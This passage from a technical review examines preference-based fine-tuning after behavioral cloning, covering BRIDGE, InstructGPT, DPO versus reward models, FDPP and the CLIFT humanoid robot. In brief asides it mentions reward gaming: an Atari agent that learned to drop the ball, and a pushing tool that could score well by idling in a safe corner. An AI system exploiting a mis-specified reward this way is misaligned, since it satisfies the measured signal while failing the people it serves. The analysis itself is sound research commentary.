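The preference baseline chose from the unfiltered list, so it also benefited from the demonstrations. The two continuous tests therefore show the effect of discarding the copies farthest from the clone, not the effect of having demonstrations. Many of those copies were bad because the researchers had added a lot of noise to them. Discarding bad candidates saves more questions when they make up a larger share of the list, so the size of BRIDGE's advantage depends on the mix the researchers chose.

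The Gridworld baseline had a similar handicap. It searched BRIDGE's candidates plus enough random policies to bring the total to 1,000, so more than 95% of its candidates were random. The comparison is cleanest in StarMDP, where the baseline could search all 1,024 deterministic policies.

Filtering the candidates also required runs that the regret figures don't include. To calculate average features for Reacher and Ant, the researchers ran every candidate 200 times before the first question. A list of 100 candidates would take 20,000 runs, including runs of the policies that the ball is supposed to keep the learner from trying. In a simulator, these runs take only computing time. A physical robot would need an accurate model of its dynamics to avoid them.

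In these two tasks, BRIDGE paired its current best policy with a random one, which worked about as well as choosing the most uncertain pair. The proof of the regret bound requires the most uncertain pair, so the bound doesn't cover the version used in these experiments. Ibarz and colleagues also found that choosing clips by uncertainty was no better than choosing them at random, and that it slowed updates to their reward model.

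In all four tasks, a program answered the questions using the true reward. In Reacher and Ant, it always chose the run with the higher reward. When two runs' rewards differ by 0.1, such an answer carries one bit of information, over 500 times as much as an answer from a person who follows the Bradley–Terry model. According to a third-party summary of the ICLR version, Macuglia and colleagues also tried noisy answers, which slowed learning and raised regret.

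BRIDGE also used ten answers per round in the continuous tasks, so a test of 200 rounds needs 2,000 answers. Giving them would take a person nearly three hours at the pace assumed for Atari, and the test would probably need more answers if the person made errors.

The researchers wrote both baselines themselves because neither algorithm had a public implementation. This was reasonable, but the baselines' performance depends on how well they were adapted, especially to continuous tasks. The researchers also didn't compare BRIDGE with simpler ways of combining demonstrations and preferences, such as a KL penalty or the imitation loss that Ibarz and colleagues used. The experiments therefore don't show whether a hard ball works better than these methods.

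### Preference-based methods since 2025

Much work on preference-based control begins with unsupervised exploration, in which the agent is rewarded for exploring before anyone compares its runs. *B-Pref*, a 2021 benchmark, includes algorithms for this stage and for a simulated teacher that compares the runs. Driss and colleagues also begin PB² this way, with a group of agents that seek out states they have rarely visited. One agent then learns to maximize the estimated reward, while the others provide different behavior for the comparisons.

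A good clone produces competent runs that may look much alike, unlike the varied runs from exploration, most of which accomplish little. Driss and colleagues report that existing preference methods get substantially worse when raters make mistakes on similar trajectories. Starting from a clone could therefore make comparisons more informative but harder for raters to judge. It might help to compare the clone with deliberately altered versions of itself, as BRIDGE partly does with its noisy copies.

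*Policy Likelihood-Based Query Sampling and Critic-Exploited Reset for Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Heo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem of asking for preferences about outdated behavior. Its method, PoLiCER, prioritizes clips that the current policy would be likely to produce. Asking only about current behavior can make the reward model fit the earliest answers too closely, so PoLiCER also resets the reward model and the critic, the network that estimates future reward, when the critic's outputs indicate a problem. PoLiCER consistently outperformed existing methods in simulated walking and manipulation tasks. Neither change requires demonstrations, but both could be useful after cloning, because the first answers concern the clone's runs and become less relevant as the policy diverges from the clone.

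Other recent methods start from a trained policy. *RoDiF* (2026) fine-tunes diffusion policies, which generate an action by removing noise from random numbers step by step and are often trained by behavioral cloning. It adjusts them directly to comparisons, using a modified form of DPO that makes cautious updates because some comparisons may be wrong. This is close to the two-stage recipe, but it doesn't use BRIDGE's ball.

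*PREFINE* (Verma, Kulur and colleagues, 2026) uses preferences to make an existing policy safer. The method builds alternative runs from the policy's own samples to provide useful contrasts, and trains the policy to avoid violations while keeping its original performance. Verma, Kulur and colleagues report over 60% fewer constraint violations and catastrophic failures. A 60% reduction would take the walking robot from one fall in 50 runs to one in 125, which is still eight times the owner's limit of one in 1,000. Agnihotri and colleagues start with a policy learned from earlier comparisons instead of demonstrations, so their setting doesn't test the value of cloning.

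Human raters are still uncommon in this work. *MAPL* (2026), a method for legged robots, uses several pretrained models as raters, each specializing in one aspect such as speed, stability or smoothness. This makes preference labels easier to collect, but the policy then learns to match the models' labels, which may not reflect what people want.

In a small test in *LEMUR* (2026), two of its authors each answered 200 questions about a simulated running robot in under 30 minutes. One was told to prefer fast running and the other calm movement with little effort. Agents trained on one person's answers learned either long, bounding strides or a low, crouched gait, while LEMUR learned a set of policies that included a balance between the two. The test shows that 200 human answers can produce visibly different behavior. But these raters knew the method and had a written goal, so they were less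 likely to reward the wrong thing than the Atari contractors, whose agent learned to drop the ball.

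## Use in language models and robots

When the two-stage recipe trains a language model, a trajectory is a prompt followed by a complete response. The state is the text so far, and each action adds one token, which is a word or part of a word. The learner doesn't have to estimate the dynamics, because the next state is always the current text plus the chosen token.

### InstructGPT

OpenAI trained its InstructGPT models in three stages: cloning demonstrations, collecting comparisons and reinforcement learning. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues describe the process in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). They started with GPT-3, a model trained to continue text from the internet, and hired about 40 contractors to demonstrate how it should follow instructions and to judge its responses.

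Contractors first wrote responses to prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate those responses. The training set had about 12,700 prompts, but many weren't independent, because the researchers built several examples from the same instruction. After one pass through the data, the log loss on held-out demonstrations stopped improving and the model began to overfit. But people rated the model's responses more highly after further passes, so the researchers trained it for 16 passes. The log loss, which the theory of cloning relies on, was therefore a poor measure of response quality.

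The researchers then trained the reward model. For each of about 33,000 prompts, a contractor ranked four to nine responses, most of them from cloned models. Ranking four responses gives six pairs and ranking nine gives 36, so the rankings contain between 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons, minus any ties. Comparisons from the same ranking overlap in the information they provide. Nine responses can be ordered in 362,880 ways, so ranking them provides at most 18.5 bits, about half of what 36 independent comparisons could provide. When the researchers shuffled the pairs from all prompts together, the reward model overfitted in a single pass over the data. They solved this by processing all the pairs from each prompt together.

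In the third step, the cloned model generated responses and learned from the reward model's scores. The researchers used PPO (proximal policy optimization), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how much each update changes the policy. For a prompt $x$ and response $y$, it maximized

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi^{\text{BC}}(y\mid x)}\right]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\text{pretraining}}\big[\log\pi(z)\big]$$

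The first part is the KL-penalized reward described earlier, with $\beta=0.02$, so one extra unit of estimated reward offsets the penalty for 50 nats of divergence from the clone. This penalty is so weak that stopping training after 256,000 responses probably did as much to limit drift.

The last term continues training the model on GPT-3's original training data. Without it, the model got worse at tasks such as translating French and answering questions about a passage, despite the KL penalty. That penalty applies only to responses to customers' prompts, just as kickstarting in NetHack applied only in states the learner visited. Adding the original data greatly reduced these declines and hardly changed how much contractors liked the responses.

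Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, to GPT-3 with worked examples in its prompt in 71%, and to the policy cloned from demonstrations in 73%. Under the Bradley–Terry model, these rates correspond to utility differences of about 1.7, 0.9 and 1.0. By this rough conversion, cloning added 0.7 units of utility to GPT-3, and the later preference-based training added another 1.0. The preference-based training also used far more human judgments, so these figures don't show that a comparison improves a model more than a demonstration does.

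The team that wrote the demonstrations also ranked the responses and judged the finished models. Contractors who had produced no training data preferred InstructGPT about as often as the team did, so the model hadn't learned only that team's tastes. Two contractors from the original team agreed with each other on 73% of comparisons. If each independently picks the better response with the same probability, that probability is about 84%. The reward model predicted the choices of contractors it had learned from 72% of the time and those of other contractors 70% of the time, nearly as often as the two contractors agreed with each other.

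The researchers told contractors to put helpfulness first when collecting training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. The reward model therefore learned a different order of priorities from the one used to judge the result.

### Direct fitting or a reward model

DPO is simpler because it fits the policy directly to the human answers. But Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues observe in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) that developers of the most capable models at the time almost always trained a reward model first and then used reinforcement learning. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 also learned from their own samples. InstructGPT's data sizes and penalty don't indicate what settings developers use for later models.

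It is not obvious why the extra step should help. In this comparison, "online" training means the policy generates new responses and the reward model labels them. People give no further feedback, so training adds no new information about their preferences after the first step.

Swamy and colleagues prove that the two approaches give the same result in an idealized case. Suppose the learner maximizes reward plus a bonus for randomness. For a reward $r$ and its best policy $\pi_r$, the formula behind DPO then simplifies to

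$$r(y_1)-r(y_2)=\log\pi_r(y_1)-\log\pi_r(y_2)$$

Since the Bradley–Terry model depends only on differences in reward, a reward model and its best policy predict every human answer equally well. If every reward function has a matching policy and training finds the optimum, training on the best-fitting reward model produces the best-fitting policy. For example, if people prefer summary A to summary B in seven of ten answers, the fitted reward gap is $\log(7/3)\approx 0.85$. If these are the only two responses, the best policy for that reward writes A 70% of the time, as does a policy fitted directly to the answers. The researchers prove a similar result for DPO with a KL penalty.

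They then tested this on summaries of online posts. Both approaches started from the same cloned policy and used the same DPO loss, human comparisons and settings. For online training, the policy wrote 25 summaries per post, and the reward model picked the best and worst as a new training pair. The table shows how often GPT-4o preferred a model's summary to one written by a person.

| Training | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
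|---|---|---|
| Cloning only | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| Direct fitting | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Direct fitting, two passes | 52.2% | not listed |
| Online training from the clone | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Online training after direct fitting | 59.3% | 59.4% |

Online training won with both model sizes. It even improved the smaller model after direct fitting had already used the same human answers. Swamy and colleagues considered five earlier or intuitive explanations and found each of them insufficient:

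- New samples may be valuable in themselves. However, their labels come from the reward model, so they contain no new human judgments.
- Online methods may stay closer to the starting policy. But both approaches used the same form of penalty here, and other researchers found that adding a KL penalty to DPO doesn't close the whole gap.
- More samples may make training easier, even if they add no information. Nearly tripling the number of training examples with additional prompts barely changed the results.
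- Reward models may learn better from a wide range of data. When the researchers used only the clone's own responses, labeled by GPT-4o, online training still improved a policy that had gone through direct fitting.
- Reward models may generalize better to unfamiliar responses. They did, but they were also more accurate on familiar ones, which this explanation doesn't account for.

The researchers favor the explanation that judging a response can be simpler than producing one. In their example of a maze, judging a run only requires checking that it reaches the goal without crossing a wall, while a policy needs a direction for every square. A 10-by-10 maze with a known layout has 100 possible goals but $4^{100}$ ways to assign one of four directions to each square. Bounds like the one for cloning grow with the logarithm of the number of possibilities, which is 4.6 for goals and 139 for policies.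 The learner could therefore identify the goal with about one-thirtieth of the data and then compute the directions.

This counting argument doesn't apply directly to the summarization test, where the reward model and the policy were networks of the same size. Swamy and colleagues instead rely on the observation that neural networks need fewer examples to learn simple functions. Reinforcement learning then searches only the policies that are best for some simple reward, whereas direct fitting has to search all policies. As evidence that judging summaries is simple, they report that a reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy.

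A later version of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, submitted to ICLR 2026, tested two tasks where judging should be about as hard as writing. In the first, the model wrote two-word summaries, and online training raised the win rate only from 21.9% to 23.2%. In the second, the score depended on how many words matched a hidden reference summary, in the same order. Judging a summary then requires knowing the reference, and anyone who knows it can copy it. Online training didn't help on this task either, and scored 0.352, compared with 0.354 for direct fitting.

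Both results fit the hypothesis, but they may not explain the whole gap. In the test that used only the clone's own responses, online training from the clone did about as well as direct fitting. In the main test, people compared summaries from many different policies, so some of direct fitting's disadvantage there may come from learning from responses unlike those of the policy being trained.

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* predicts a larger advantage for reward models in tasks that require longer planning, including robotics. But computing a good policy from a reward requires knowing what each action does, and a robot, unlike a language model, has to learn this.

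### FDPP: new preferences for a trained robot

A cloned robot policy may do its task well but not meet a requirement that comes up later. *FDPP* (Chen, Jha and colleagues, 2025) uses comparisons to adapt diffusion policies to such requirements. A diffusion policy usually needs 100 to 200 demonstrations for a single task, so collecting a new set for every requirement would be expensive.

A person compares pairs of individual states from the clone's runs, and a reward model learns from 1,024 such pairs per requirement. At the three to five seconds per answer that Christiano and colleagues reported, labeling the pairs for one requirement would take between 51 and 85 minutes. PPO then trains the policy, treating each noise-removal step as an action. The divergence between the old and new action distributions is hard to calculate, so the method penalizes an upper bound on it, the sum of the divergences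 at each noise-removal step.

Chen and colleagues tested FDPP on two simulated tasks. In the first, a round tool pushes a T-shaped block to a target, with the new requirement that the tool stay out of a marked region. In the second, a seven-jointed arm stacks one block on another, and people preferred either a smaller distance between the blocks' centers or a smaller angle between their sides.

| Requirement | Success before → after | Change in the preferred feature |
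|---|---|---|
| Avoid the marked region | 98% → 90% | Runs avoiding it: 0% → 100% |
| Center the blocks | 88% → 92% | Final distance: 3.9 → 0.9 cm |
| Align the blocks | 88% → 96% | Final angle: 33° → 21° |

The paper's text describes the 0% and 100% as the share of runs that enter the region, which would mean training had the opposite of the intended effect. The pictured runs and the stated conclusion suggest the numbers are instead the share that avoid it. Avoiding the region made the average run about twice as long, because the tool had to take a detour. The paper doesn't state the number of test runs, so the small gains in stacking success may be due to chance.

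The reward covers only the new requirement, so in the pushing task a tool that stayed in a safe corner and never touched the block could score well. The policy's ability to do the original task comes from the clone, and only the KL penalty preserves it during fine-tuning. In pushing, a small penalty let the policy follow the reward but greatly reduced its success rate, while a large one kept it from changing much. The penalty's effect on stacking was less clear, probably because well-placed blocks also make a stable stack.

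These preferences are also unusually easy to learn. Each depends on a position, a distance or an angle, so an engineer could have written the reward by hand. A preference for gentle or natural movement would be a harder test.

### CLIFT: a humanoid robot that learns from its own runs

*CLIFT* (Chen, Srikanth et al., 2026) applied a version of the recipe to a physical humanoid robot, the Unitree G1. The robot's policy was Gemini Robotics On-Device, a Google DeepMind model that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Users can submit examples for imitation training and receive a tuned policy, but they cannot access the model's parameters, gradients or action probabilities. CLIFT therefore cannot use PPO or an explicit KL penalty, and must express all feedback as examples to imitate.

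For each of three tasks, an operator controlled the robot through a virtual-reality headset and recorded two hours of demonstrations. After the policy was cloned, one expert compared 100 pairs of runs in total across the tasks. The runs came from the cloned policy and from the operator, whose runs included some failed attempts. The expert watched each pair side by side from three camera angles and considered whether the task succeeded, how clean the grasps were, how smoothly the robot moved and how safely it made contact.

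These answers are too few to train a reward model from scratch, so Chen and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 to score frames from each run from 0 to 100, using written descriptions of progress and failure. They sampled 12 sets of scores per run and kept the set that best fitted the expert's choices. They then trained a smaller vision-language model to reproduce the selected scores.

This selection is a weak test of whether the scores reflect the expert's judgment. Each pair of runs has 144 possible combinations of scores, and only one has to agree with the expert. If the scores were random, the chance that no combination agreed would be about one in 2.7 million. Most of the information in the reward probably comes from GPT-5.5 and the written descriptions. The researchers shuffled the frames and told GPT-5.5 to ignore their order, so its scores can hardly reflect how smoothly the robot moved. They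 didn't test a version without the 100 comparisons, so the value of the human answers is unknown.

The robot then improved in cycles:

1. The current policy performs each task 100 times.
2. The reward model scores the runs, which the software divides into short segments.
3. A segment gets a positive label if its score is in the top 30% among segments from other runs that began in a similar-looking situation. All others get a negative label.
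4. The base model trains again on the demonstrations, which always count as positive, and on all labeled segments so far.
5. The new policy runs with the instruction to produce "positive" behavior.

Comparing only similar situations lets a good recovery count as positive even if the run later fails. CLIFT takes its two labels from π*0.6, a 2025 method for training robot models on their own experience. According to Chen and colleagues, π*0.6 estimates value only from success or failure, so it ignores the quality of the movement.

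The table gives success rates over 100 runs per task for the Gemini model and for π0.5, a model with publicly available parameters.

| Task | Gemini, clone → two cycles | π0.5, clone → two cycles |
|---|---|---|
| Pack an object in a box | 93% → 100% | 59% → 76% |
| Put a bottle in a carrier | 70% → 98% | 50% → 56% |
| Pass a plate between hands and set it down | 53% → 96% | 5% → 30% |

The improvements on the last two Gemini tasks are far too large to be due to chance. Elsewhere, the paper gives different figures for these tasks (88% and 84% for Gemini, 46% on both for π0.5), so the size of the gap between the models is uncertain, although Gemini is well ahead in both versions.

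A simpler variant imitated only the 30% of runs with the highest total scores. It did about as well on the first two tasks but reached only about 84% on the plate task. The clone had failed in 47 of its first 100 attempts at that task, and this variant could not use the good parts of failed runs.

The robot also learned behavior that nobody had demonstrated. It turned a box with its fingers to make it easier to grasp, and tried again when a bottle missed the carrier. Like the walking robot's sidestep, these behaviors handle situations missing from the demonstrations. They also show that a learner can sometimes find such a recovery in its own runs.

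The robot practiced and was tested on the same fixed set of five to ten starting layouts per task, so the results don't show how well it would handle new ones. A fixed criterion separate from the reward model determined success, so errors in the reward model can't have inflated the success rates. The researchers didn't report separate measurements of smoothness or safety, although the expert had judged both.

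### Where practice departs from the theory

The theory behind BRIDGE assumes that the demonstrator already does what the raters like best. InstructGPT comes closest to meeting this assumption, because the same team wrote and ranked responses, but people still preferred the comparison-trained model to the clone. FDPP is for cases where the assumption is false. If the clone in the pushing task always enters the marked region, a policy that always avoids it shares no runs with the clone, so their Hellinger distance is 1. A ball around the clone with a radius below 1 would therefore exclude the policy people want.

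In the theory, people also judge a new pair of runs in every round. FDPP and CLIFT instead collect all their comparisons before fine-tuning and then keep the reward model fixed. InstructGPT used some comparisons of responses from later policies, but most came from the clones. Its policy then produced 256,000 responses that only the reward model scored. A regret bound based on one human answer per round doesn't apply to this kind of training. People also can't correct the reward model during this training when the policy starts doing something new, such as CLIFT's second attempt with the bottle.

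None of these systems computes a radius that is guaranteed to contain the best policy. InstructGPT and FDPP use a penalty whose strength the researchers chose. CLIFT has no access to action probabilities, so it can't measure its distance from the clone and relies instead on keeping the demonstrations in the training data.

A strict limit would be hard to use with language models anyway. Suppose a policy draws $m$ responses from the clone and keeps the best one. If there are no ties, its squared Hellinger distance from the clone is

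$$1-\frac{2\sqrt m}{m+1}$$

The distance is 0.24 for the better of two responses, 0.37 for the best of three and 0.78 for the best of 25. A radius of 0.3 would therefore allow the best-of-two policy but not the best-of-three policy. The KL divergence for the best of 25 is only 2.3 nats, and InstructGPT's penalty for that divergence would subtract less than 0.05 units of reward.
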